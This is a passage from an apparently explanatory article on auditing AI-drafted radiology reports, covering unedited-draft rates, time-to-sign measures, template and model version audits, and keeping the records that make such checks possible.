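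The software can count the second row automatically, but someone has to compare drafts with images to fill in the first row. A sample of the unedited reports would be the best place to start. A low share of unedited drafts doesn't prove careful checking, because a radiologist can rewrite half the sentences for style and leave the false one unchanged.

The time from opening a scan to signing its report has similar problems. An experienced radiologist may need only a few seconds for a clear X-ray, while someone who takes ten minutes may have spent most of that time on the telephone. Comparisons are more useful within one type of examination and for the same radiologist over time. If a radiologist's typical time for a chest CT falls from eight minutes to three after AI drafts are introduced, reviewers could check more of that person's reports. The department should avoid setting a minimum time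 as a target, because radiologists could meet it by waiting before they sign.

Auditing reports by template version can show that an error began with a particular change to the text. If radiologists delete the adrenal line from 2% of reports under the old version and 40% under the new one, something is wrong with the new version. But if nobody notices that the scan no longer reaches the adrenal glands, nobody deletes the line, and the faulty template appears to work. The audit therefore also needs to compare some reports with the images. The same applies to versions of a drafting model, whose errors are harder to track because they may be worded differently each time.

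Departments can make these checks only if their software keeps the original draft, the template and model versions, and the times when the report was opened and signed. Palmer reports that Microsoft planned to end support for PowerScribe 360, a popular dictation program, in summer 2026, which has given many practices reason to look for a replacement. Those practices could make keeping these records a condition of purchase.
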